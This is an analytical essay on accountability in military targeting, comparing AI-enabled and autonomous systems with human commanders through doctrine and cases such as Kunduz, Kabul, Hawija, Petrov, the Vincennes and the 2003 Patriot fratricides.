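# Accountability, speed and recklessness in military decisions: AI compared with human commanders

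## How a military decision is made and who answers for it

Accountability in war is the obligation of people who use armed force to explain their decisions and face criminal, disciplinary, financial or political consequences for them. It has become one of the main points of dispute over military artificial intelligence (AI). Critics argue that automated systems speed up attacks beyond what people can check, reduce the care taken over each one and leave nobody answerable for the result. Others reply that human soldiers and commanders also err, act recklessly and mostly escape punishment, so AI should be compared with that record rather than with an ideal. This human baseline is the rate of error, and of accountability for error, when people decide without the AI system in question.

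An air strike usually results from a series of decisions that different people make over hours or weeks, and software can be used in nearly every one. Both camps tend to talk about "the decision" as if one person made it at one moment.

### One air strike, from nomination to damage assessment

Targeting is the military term for choosing targets, ranking them, and matching a weapon or some non-violent means to each. American doctrine, set out in *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), divides the process into six phases. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) describes much the same cycle for Britain and NATO. This section follows an example through the cycle from *Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2017), a set of teaching slides, in which the target is the headquarters of an armed force that threatens civilians in Tripoli.

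The process starts with the joint force commander, who is in charge of the land, sea and air units in a campaign. Before anyone chooses specific targets, the commander sets the objectives, ranks the kinds of target that serve them and decides who may approve what.

In the second phase, an analyst opens an electronic folder on the headquarters and fills it with intelligence about where it is, what happens inside and which parts it cannot work without. If the commander sees a high risk that the analysts have misread the building, or that civilians also use it, intelligence agencies can vet the file. Vetting is optional because the agencies could not vet every target, and their answer does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs say the agencies' role is to clarify the uncertainty, not to share in the risk of the strike. A validation board then checks the target against the commander's guidance,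 the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). Hospitals, schools and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list.

Many of the proposals at this stage come from software. Tollast and colleagues report that Israel keeps AI-enabled databases that store and update thousands of possible targets before a conflict, and that the United States uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to manage and partly automate its targeting work.

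The next step is to choose a weapon. Specialists enter the target's size, shape and hardness and the angle at which the bomb would fall into a model, which predicts the level of damage. They also estimate collateral damage, the harm to civilians and their property. For the Tripoli headquarters, Van Hoofstat lists a Mk-82 bomb, a casualty estimate of "D:250, N:12" (apparently 250 people by day and 12 by night) and an instruction to attack only at night. Computers already do part of this arithmetic in some armed forces. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out authorising a strike solely through a "mechanistic or numeric process". *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article that traces such calculation back to the Vietnam War, argues that relying heavily on models can crowd out the judgement this rule protects.

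In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or changes a ranked list of targets, of which the headquarters is only one. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander and the staff, but the decision stays with the commander. If the expected civilian harm exceeds the threshold for that theatre of war, the target goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Orders then go out to the units.

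In the fifth phase, the aircrew plan the flight, and before they release the bomb someone has to confirm that the building is still the right one and still worth attacking. This is the first phase in which software can act rather than only propose, because a weapon with suitable sensors could find, choose and strike a target without further human input.

In the last phase, analysts assess whether the bomb hit, whether it had the intended effect, what else it damaged and whether to strike again. The purpose of this assessment is military feedback, so someone has to order a separate inquiry to find out whether anyone broke the law.

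The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which allows days or weeks of preparation. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, and the same checks have to fit into whatever time is available. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may need much less coordination and approval to go from detecting a target to attacking it. Tollast and colleagues expect a large war, with hundreds of strikes a day, to push approval down to mid-level and even junior commanders. They cite one European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. One principle of Britain's Defence Targeting Enterprise is "automation by default, human by exception".

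Many legal and humanitarian experts object to this priority on speed because less time means a less thorough review. A number of the practitioners whom Tollast and colleagues interviewed disagreed, arguing that enemies ignore legal and humanitarian rules, so a force that slows down to follow them accepts too much risk. Tollast and colleagues are sceptical of promises to deliver both speed and thorough review, since a legal review is an extra step that takes time. They also concede that little public data exists on whether recent digital targeting has skipped its checks.

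### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

Two kinds of system come up throughout the debate. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets or courses of action for a person who makes the formal decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, place autonomous weapons only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle and decision support in several phases. They also distinguish the two by how they cause harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it can attack at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it.

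Much of the argument is about how much protection that person provides. The human's role is usually described in one of three ways. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack, as when an operator authorises a drone strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon will fire unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, no person is involved once the weapon is activated. Some weapons don't fit neatly into these categories. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), gives the example of loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop, which circle over an area and can attack once preset conditions hold. The labels also describe only the moment of attack. A pilot who bombs the Tripoli headquarters is in the loop even if software found the building, estimated the casualties and put it at the top of the list.

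Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, weakens human oversight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* how people keep relying on an output even when other information calls it into question, especially under stress. An officer who launches an attack based on the output alone becomes what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp", and the software has in effect made the decision. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, add that incentives and political resistance to accountability can make oversight ineffective even when it formally meets the in-the-loop requirement. The ICRC still sees potential benefits in such tools. Used carefully, they could give commanders a fuller picture in less time, and armed forces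 could build systems specifically to spot civilians or protective emblems and alert troops to them.

Many governments and campaigners have settled on the standard of "meaningful human control", which requires people to understand and direct a weapon's use well enough to be responsible for it. They disagree about when people must exercise that control. Mako favours design rules that require either points at which a human can veto an attack or clear limits on where the weapon may operate. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, thinks a commander exercises control earlier, by choosing the categories of target and the limits within which the system works, so a last-second veto is the wrong test. He holds that a commander who does this remains responsible even though the system carries out the attack.

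Filler's version suits fast weapons, where a veto may have little practical effect. As he accepts, it depends heavily on prediction. A commander who cannot foresee what the system will do within its limits controls very little by setting them. The ICRC would therefore ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict, and limit the area, duration and number of attacks for the rest.

### Three duties in the law of war

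International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, contains many rules. Three of them carry most of the dispute.

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at military objectives and never at civilians or civilian objects, so the crew may bomb the headquarters but not the clinic beside it. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. For example, an army may not destroy a full apartment block to kill one sentry. The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to reduce the harm, so planners strike the headquarters at night, when 12 people are at risk instead of 250.

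States interpret the duties differently. NATO (2016) told its planners that when targets have similar military value, they should choose the one with the least risk of collateral damage. The United States recorded that it did not accept this wording.

Proportionality and precautions depend on what the attacker could reasonably know and do beforehand. A strike that kills civilians may therefore be lawful, and one that kills nobody may be unlawful because the attacker made no checks beforehand. The ICRC insists that people must make these legal judgements. A machine can count the residents of a building, but a person has to judge whether the attack is lawful and remains accountable for that judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that states may gradually come to accept a probability score in place of the legal assessment.

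### Forms of accountability

Six forms of accountability can follow a strike that goes wrong.

| Form | What it is for | Who can set it in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability of the person who acts | Punishing war crimes and deterring others | Prosecutors of the state concerned, of another state with jurisdiction, or of the International Criminal Court where it has jurisdiction |
| Command responsibility | Punishing a commander who failed to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates | The same prosecutors |
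| Military discipline | Keeping up standards inside the force, including against carelessness that is not a crime | Superiors in the chain of command |
| Compensation | Making good a loss, or at least acknowledging it | Victims, where a court or claims scheme will hear them; the military itself, by voluntary payment |
| State responsibility | Making a state end and repair a breach of international law | Other states, chiefly the injured one |
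| Political oversight | Correcting policy and removing the people in charge of it | Parliaments, ministers, public inquiries, voters |

Much of what the right-hand column lists is up to the state whose forces did the harm. Victims can start few proceedings on their own, and Mako points out that those who sue face state immunity and classified evidence.

The forms of accountability also differ in what must be proved about an individual. A criminal court needs a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove when software stood between the officer and the target. State responsibility requires no guilty individual. Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, holds that a state answers for its military's wrongful acts even when a machine carried them out. Mako doubts that lawyers could attribute an unpredictable system's actions to the state. Kuwali's position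 seems stronger, because the armed forces that field the weapon are an organ of the state whatever the weapon does.

Military discipline requires even less. Filler describes a United States Navy rule that a captain loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because she was responsible for the ship and the people on watch. The rule doesn't depend on whether a junior officer or an autopilot was steering. Political accountability can extend further. Tollast and colleagues warn that in a fast war, ministers will bear the political consequences of actions outside their control.

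### Errors, care and answering for the result

Arguments about AI and human commanders often confuse three questions. The first is who makes fewer errors, measured by outcomes such as how often a bomb falls on the wrong people. The second is who takes more care before an attack. The opposite of such care is irresponsibility, which means acting without due care or in the expectation that no one will have to answer. Counting errors doesn't reliably show who was careful, because a careful staff can still kill a family if an informant lied, and a reckless officer can be lucky for months. The third question is who answers for the decision afterwards.

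People tend to cite technical evidence on questions it does not address. Filler illustrates this with two properties that engineers like to advertise, reliability and traceability. A reliable system performs to its specification, but a system trained on city streets can do so in a farming district and still flag ordinary villagers as hostile. Traceability lets investigators reconstruct how a system produced an output. Filler thinks machine logs may expose a commander's reasoning better than memory ever did, but a log only supplies evidence, which someone must still use to hold a person accountable.

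A military can become more accurate and less accountable at the same time, as an invented example shows. A targeting staff carries out 100 strikes and hits the wrong people in ten. Each file names the officer who confirmed the identification, and in four cases that officer loses their post. The force then brings in an AI system that cuts the errors to five. In all five, the operator followed the procedure, the commander relied on a certified test and the manufacturer met the contract, so nobody faces consequences.

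The new system makes half as many errors, and the number that no one answers for has fallen from six to five. It is still less accountable, because the chance that someone loses their post over an error has dropped from 40 per cent to zero. That gives the next officer one less reason to check the file carefully.

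## How human militaries have answered for wrongful killings, 1968 to 2021

In the invented example, officers lost their posts over four errors out of ten. Real militaries have usually punished far less. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, examined 216 cases in which the US military accepted that its air strikes had probably killed or injured civilians, and found no disciplinary action in any of the records. Courts have imprisoned some soldiers and commanders for killing civilians, but mostly for intentional killings. When a military has called the deaths a mistake, the people involved have tended to receive a reprimand or no penalty.

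### Convictions after My Lai and Sarajevo

On 16 March 1968, a company of American infantry entered the South Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting to fight a Viet Cong battalion. The soldiers found women, children and old men, and killed them at close range over several hours. The US Army counted 347 dead, while the memorial at the site lists 504. Officers in the division concealed the killings, and the Army began a serious investigation only after a former soldier wrote to Washington a year later.

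The Army charged soldiers over the My Lai killings and officers over the cover-up, but won only one conviction. In 1971 a court martial found Lieutenant William Calley, a platoon leader, guilty of the premeditated murder of 22 people and sentenced him to life imprisonment. Reviewing authorities cut the sentence to 20 years and then to 10. President Nixon had him moved to house arrest, and Calley was out on parole by the end of 1974. Other courts martial acquitted Captain Ernest Medina, whose orders Calley claimed to have followed, and Colonel Oran Henderson, the brigade commander accused of the cover-up.

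Only one person, a junior officer, was convicted for the 1968 My Lai massacre, even though the evidence was unusually strong. The victims were unarmed, many soldiers had watched the killings, and an Army photographer had taken pictures.

Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, received a much heavier punishment. He commanded the forces around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994, while snipers and gunners killed hundreds of civilians and wounded thousands as they fetched water, shopped or attended funerals. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him in 2003, and in 2006 its appeal judges raised his sentence from 20 years to life. The judges inferred his intent largely from the pattern and duration of the attacks and from his control over the troops. Prosecutors did not have to show that Galić had fired a shot himself or identify who fired each shell.

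The Galić case shows that a court can convict a commander who acted through a long chain of subordinates. An international tribunal tried him because his own side did not. The judges also found a deliberate campaign against civilians, so the case differs from one in which a staff bombs the wrong building.

### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130U gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières, or MSF). They mistook it for a similar-looking Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. Doctors Without Borders (2016) counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. American investigators had put the number at 30 or more, and the US government did not independently verify the figure of 42.

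MSF had given US officials the hospital's correct coordinates, and the hospital was on the military's no-strike list. But the crew had no ready access to the list during the attack, according to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, issued with the investigation by CENTCOM, the US command for the region. Firing began at about 2:08 in the morning. At about 2:19, MSF staff began telling American officials that their hospital was under attack, but the warning had to pass through several levels of command. The ground commander stopped the attack at about 2:38, after roughly half an hour of firing, most of it after the first warning. The investigators judged that several people had responded inadequately in that time.

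Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the investigation, and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses. They blamed human errors, made worse by equipment and procedural failures, and said fatigue and the pace of operations had contributed. CENTCOM (2016) announced that the conduct of 16 service members, including a general, warranted possible discipline. Their superiors suspended or removed people from command, issued reprimands, ordered counselling and retraining, and sent three aircrew members to boards that would review their certification to fly. None of the 16 faced criminal charges. The military made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

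This was a real degree of accountability, and a reprimand can end an officer's chances of promotion. But the military set the limits of its own inquiry. General John Campbell, who commanded the American force in Afghanistan, appointed the investigators and then chose which of their findings to accept. In the published version, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), he approved some of the general findings and rejected the rest as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike. He also replaced the investigators' recommendations with his own, which kept several of their points. One was that each headquarters should bear the risk that came with its power to approve operations, instead of keeping the power and passing the risk down to subordinate units. This suggests that some headquarters had been passing the risk down. The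 military withheld the 16 names, so the public could not check who had answered for what.

Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but he did not call the strike a war crime. CENTCOM said that the term is typically reserved for intentional acts and that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital.

The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 led to even less accountability. During the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone crew attacked a car that analysts thought an Islamic State operative was using to carry explosives. The missile killed ten civilians, including the driver, who worked for an American charity, and seven children from his family. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes how the team read ordinary behaviour as evidence of a plot. The driver had loaded a package carefully and stopped at a Taliban checkpoint,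 and someone had opened and shut a gate behind his car. This is an example of confirmation bias, the habit of fitting new information to an existing belief.

Officials first claimed to have destroyed a vehicle full of bombs. After the *New York Times* showed otherwise, the Pentagon called the strike a tragic mistake. The Air Force's inspector general blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. In December 2021, the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

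In both cases, people mistook the target for an enemy. Sixteen people faced possible discipline after Kunduz, and nobody was disciplined after Kabul. The facts may explain part of the difference, since the Kunduz crew kept firing while warnings came in. But both outcomes also depended on senior officers and officials, who had wide discretion over whether to punish anyone.

### The civilian casualty files

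Kunduz and Kabul received worldwide attention, so they are weak evidence of what happens after an ordinary strike. The best evidence is the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Azmat Khan, an investigative reporter, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued, and by December 2021 had obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866. Officials classed 216 reports as credible, meaning they thought it more likely than not that a strike had caused civilian casualties.

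| What Khan found in the records | Result |
|---|---|
| Assessments obtained | 1,311 of at least 2,866 |
| Reports that the military judged credible | 216 |
| Findings of wrongdoing | 0 |
| Disciplinary actions | 0 |
| Possible violations of the rules of engagement | 1 |
| Credible cases with a full investigation recommended | Fewer than 12 per cent |
| Condolence payments | Fewer than 12 |
| Assessments in which officials visited the site | 1 |
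| Assessments in which officials interviewed survivors or witnesses | 2 |

The military replied that an honest mistake, made on the best available information, is not in itself a reason for discipline. That is reasonable, and some of the 216 cases fit it. In more than half of them, someone had entered the target area after the weapon was on its way. But telling an honest mistake from a careless one requires an investigation, and the military seldom investigated thoroughly. In many cases, the unit that carried out the strike also assessed it.

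Most assessments relied on video from the air, which was often too short to show anything. In January 2017, a preplanned strike in Mosul killed 16 civilians and left a nearby house used by Islamic State fighters untouched. The officials who assessed the strike saw no dead civilians in their 82 seconds of footage from after it, and dismissed the report of deaths. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in 2020, after years of inquiries from the *New York Times*.

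Khan also found signs of irresponsibility. An analyst who recorded strikes told her that superiors would have the cameras pointed elsewhere when they knew they had hit a bad target. People who worked with Talon Anvil, a secret unit that directed many of the strikes in Syria, said it frequently sidestepped the procedures meant to protect civilians. These accounts describe people who acted as if nobody would make them explain themselves, but they come from individuals, some of them anonymous, and don't establish how common such conduct was.

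Haste explains only some of the wrongful killings. Most strikes in the campaign came from dynamic targeting, and staff sometimes checked for civilians using as little as 11 seconds of video. But at the sites Khan visited, misidentification was just as common in strikes planned far in advance. The planners of those strikes had more time to question their first impressions but did not always do so.

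Payments to victims were rare in the air war and more common where troops fought on the ground. Human Rights Watch (2007) described 496 claims files from Iraq and Afghanistan, most of them from 2003 to 2006, in which the United States had paid families for 164 incidents. It accepted responsibility in about half of those incidents and paid up to $2,500 as an expression of sympathy in the rest. For 2019, The Intercept (2020) reported 65 condolence payments in Afghanistan and six in Iraq. Families in other countries received none, although the military acknowledged killing 21 civilians in Syria in the first half of that year. One likely reason is that families living near an American base could file a claim there, while those in a Syrian village under bombardment had nobody to approach.

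### Why there is no human error rate

These files can't give a reliable error rate for human targeting. American forces carried out more than 50,000 air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over roughly the same years, and dividing the 216 credible cases by that total would give about 0.4 per cent. But the strikes took place in three countries and the assessments cover only two, and Khan had obtained fewer than half of the assessments. The assessments also leave out any strike that nobody reported. And a credible case isn't necessarily an error, because a lawful attack on a correctly identified target can also kill civilians.

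The military's count was also too low. In its records, misidentification played a part in 4 per cent of cases, but Khan found it was a major factor at 17 per cent of the sites she visited. Where no journalist or outside organisation had already investigated on the ground, she found that the real death toll was nearly double what the military had acknowledged. The gap was far wider for a 2016 strike on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar. The military accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might have died, while Khan documented more than 120 deaths.

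The evidence on punishment is firmer, though incomplete. The assessment forms usually had room for findings of wrongdoing or recommended discipline, so it is significant that they contain neither. But Hathaway and Khan report that the military could not find many of its full investigations, and a superior may have reprimanded someone without recording it in these files.

The record is also mostly American. Hathaway and Khan chose the United States partly for its military reach and influence on other armed forces, and partly because they had its secret records. Openness makes the American military easier to criticise than forces that publish nothing, so these files don't establish that it behaves worse. An Australian inquiry, for example, found that 25 current or former members of Australia's forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan, and that the abuses had gone undetected for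 years. The military later disbanded a special forces squadron.

Kevin Jon Heller uses the human record to defend autonomous weapons. The lawyer Marta Bo objects in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that comparing AI's targeting errors with human ones lacks a benchmark, because statistics on the human errors do not exist. Her objection applies equally to claims that AI is more accurate than humans and to claims that it is less accurate. It has less force against a comparison of who answers for known deaths, because the files contain some evidence on that.

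### How a shared decision leaves nobody to blame

The clearest example in Hathaway and Khan's explanation for the lack of accountability is a June 2015 strike on Hawija, Iraq. American staff planned the attack on an Islamic State car-bomb factory, and Dutch aircraft dropped the bombs. The Dutch would attack only if the expected number of civilian deaths was zero. Staff who match weapons to targets spent hours changing the munitions until their model gave that estimate. The Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that such reworking was standard practice in the campaign. Others described commanders who wanted both a building completely destroyed and a low estimate of civilian harm.

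The planners thought the nearest civilian structure at risk was a shed. They did not know that displaced families were living in the abandoned houses around the factory. The bombs set off the explosives inside the factory, and as many as 70 civilians died.

Everyone in the chain could give a partly true account of this that left them blameless. The staff who ran the model could feel that the commander had forced them to produce an unrealistic estimate. The commander could point to an estimate within the permitted limit and to information that had seemed sound. Both could blame the intelligence, which gave no warning of the families or the second explosion.

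At Hawija, people caused wrongful harm and no one was made to answer for it. This accountability gap arose without any autonomous weapon, which is why the case matters for the later argument about machines. Blame could have been assigned, since someone chose to demand both heavy destruction and a low estimate, but the division of labour made it easy for nobody to assign it. Hathaway and Khan can trace this because investigators took statements from the staff. No such statements exist for most other strikes, so how often the same thing happened is unknown.

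Inquiries then tend to end once officials call the killing a mistake. President Reagan called it an understandable accident when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and officials used similar words after Kunduz and Kabul. Hathaway and Khan argue that governments often choose such words to play down their failures and avoid accountability. Officials who call a strike a mistake are usually right that no one meant to kill civilians, but someone may still have been reckless, which Hathaway and Khan define as consciously and unjustifiably disregarding a known or obvious risk to civilians. They point out that several international courts have accepted recklessness as sufficient for certain war crimes, and that American guidance does not reflect this. If investigators stop once they have established that the crew at Kunduz did not know about the hospital, they never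 ask what risk the crew knowingly took.

In another strike from the files, in 2017, planners were about to attack a house in Iraq that they believed Islamic State fighters used as sleeping quarters when someone saw three children on the roof. The case went back to the targeting team. By the next day, the team had added the children to the casualty estimate and reclassified the house as a weapons factory. A factory was a more valuable target, so the strike could go ahead without review by a higher authority, even though the team now expected more harm to civilians. Khan later visited the site and found that 12 civilians had died. She found no evidence of an Islamic State target there, although the group had used a building across the street. The team may have believed the new label, but they knew about the children, and relabelling the house removed a check that existed for such cases.

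### Reform and the Pentagon's 2022 plan

Defenders of human command can point to evidence that militaries learn from such deaths. After Kunduz, Campbell ordered extra training for more than 9,000 personnel, and aircraft in Afghanistan began taking off with the no-strike list already in their systems. The second change fixed the fault that had left the gunship crew without the hospital's location.

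An aircrew's access to the no-strike list could not protect civilians when the list itself was wrong. In Mosul in February 2017, planners took a hospital off the list because they believed civilians had left and only Islamic State was using it. Analysts had seen children at the site a week earlier, but the planners decided that attacking at night would deal with the risk. The strike killed four civilians and injured six.

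Preventing that kind of error requires studying many cases together, which the military did little of for years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Defense University had a chance to do so in a 2018 study of civilian deaths. But Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who worked on the study, told Khan that almost all of his findings from the casualty assessments had been cut from the report.

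A broader reform followed the Kabul strike. In January 2022, a month after Khan's reporting appeared, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had found the Pentagon poorly organised and resourced for the task. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan came out that August and provided for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In December 2023, Austin approved a department-wide instruction to carry out the plan's aims.

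These measures are mainly meant to prevent and respond to harm, and they do little to hold individuals accountable. Those priorities may be sensible. Hathaway, who wrote the article's proposals for reform without Khan, doubts that prosecuting more individuals would reduce errors caused by a faulty system. She would put more weight on the state's legal duty to correct a system that keeps causing the same kinds of deaths. On this view, a military could protect civilians better in future even if few of its members were held accountable for past killings.

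It is hard to know whether the 2022 plan would have achieved this. In 2024, Hathaway considered its effect still unclear, and the Pentagon later cut the staff who were supposed to carry it out.

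## People supervising fast weapons, 1983 to 2003

The Pentagon's civilian casualty files mostly describe people misjudging what they saw. When weapons detect and track threats automatically, people must instead decide within minutes or seconds whether the machine is right. Three examples predate the current generation of AI. In 1983 a Soviet officer dismissed a false satellite warning of a nuclear attack. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down an airliner that its computers had tracked correctly. In 2003 American Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles.

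### Petrov and the satellite warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a ballistic missile, and then four more. Petrov had no weapon to fire, but he had to assess the warning and report to his superiors, who would advise the Soviet leadership.

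Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he had decided within about five minutes and had put the odds at roughly even. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although newly launched missiles would still have been below its horizon. He then had to wait to see whether anything landed. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

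Most of this account comes from interviews that Petrov gave after the story became public in the 1990s. Nobody can prove the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war, because his superiors would still have had a chance to doubt the warning and wait for the radar. He also thought that another officer on the same shift might have raised the alarm, which would mean that the safeguard that night depended on who was on duty.

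### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines long-range radar, computers and displays, and can track many aircraft at once. After the ship shot down an Iran Air flight, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The crew still had to do that, and the fullest account of how they did it is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony for the report.

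At 06:43 GMT on 3 July 1988, the Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded about the aircraft | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as local orders required for aircraft from Iran |
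| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reported a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and a colleague tagged it "F-14" on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told its commander it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him |
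| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

All 290 people on board died. The airliner had climbed steadily from take-off and stayed inside its assigned air corridor.

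The F-14 report came from a display that the supervisor had set wrongly. In the system called identification friend or foe (IFF), an aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. Aegis received only the airliner's real code, which was of a type that both civilian and military aircraft use. The supervisor was reading a separate display, which he had pointed at the airport when the plane took off and had not moved for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the query. Once a colleague had typed "F-14" onto the large screen, the mistake looked like established fact to everyone else. The supervisor had also checked a timetable of commercial flights, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

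The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the petty officer who made them had a readout showing the aircraft climbing. He worried that the gunfight was distracting the officers, so he repeated his warnings at every break on the voice circuit and was shouting by the end. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person already convinced of an attack rejects data that doesn't fit. Fogarty also considered whether the petty officer had simply confused range with altitude. Several crew members later remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet. In one case, investigators matched that figure to a moment 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

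Rogers relied on an experienced officer beside him to watch the air threat, who also had to handle radio traffic with other ships. General George Crist, who headed CENTCOM, wrote that a quick look at the officer's console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The officer passed on the reports instead, and said afterwards that he'd had no reason to doubt the people making them. Rogers had reorganised his team for the Gulf to put this officer next to him, which left someone less experienced in the post that would normally have provided a second check.

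Captain Rogers's large screen did not show altitude, and he was watching the boats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and only 20 to 30 seconds of that came after the first report of a descent.

The airliner's crew never answered the ship's repeated warnings. Fogarty thought the pilots, busy with the climb and two sets of controllers, were probably not listening to the distress frequency. He also criticised the warnings for not making clear which aircraft they were meant for. On another American ship, the USS Sides, some operators had identified the plane as a commercial flight, and the captain judged it no threat to his own ship.

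Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on Aegis, he "might not have engaged". Aegis had recorded the aircraft's height, speed and code but had not identified it as an airliner, so this conclusion favours the machine over the crew less than it appears to. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired even without the two false reports, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and would not answer. He added that a plane at 13,000 feet could still attack. But Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, an automatic weapon programmed to apply his reasoning would have shot down Flight 655 even with accurate data.

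### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that tracks, classifies and shoots down incoming targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which any delay could be fatal. But in 30 days, Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

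Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just started to descend. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

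Programmers had based the classification rules on anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world, rather than those Iraq was known to have, so the rules were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's IFF transponder had failed, probably because it lost power without any warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for aircraft returning without IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew theirs had failed. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

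The Patriot crew had few ways to discover any of this. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The Register (2004) quoted an account that blamed "inexperienced US troops" who relied heavily on technology. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as fully trained, but not for the situation they faced that night. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

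Eleven days later, on 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the aircraft had been mistaken for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board had too little data to determine the exact causes of such incidents, but it found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

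### Time to doubt

Human supervisors corrected a machine in 1983, overrode correct machine data in 1988 and failed to stop a machine's error in 2003. They also worked under very different conditions.

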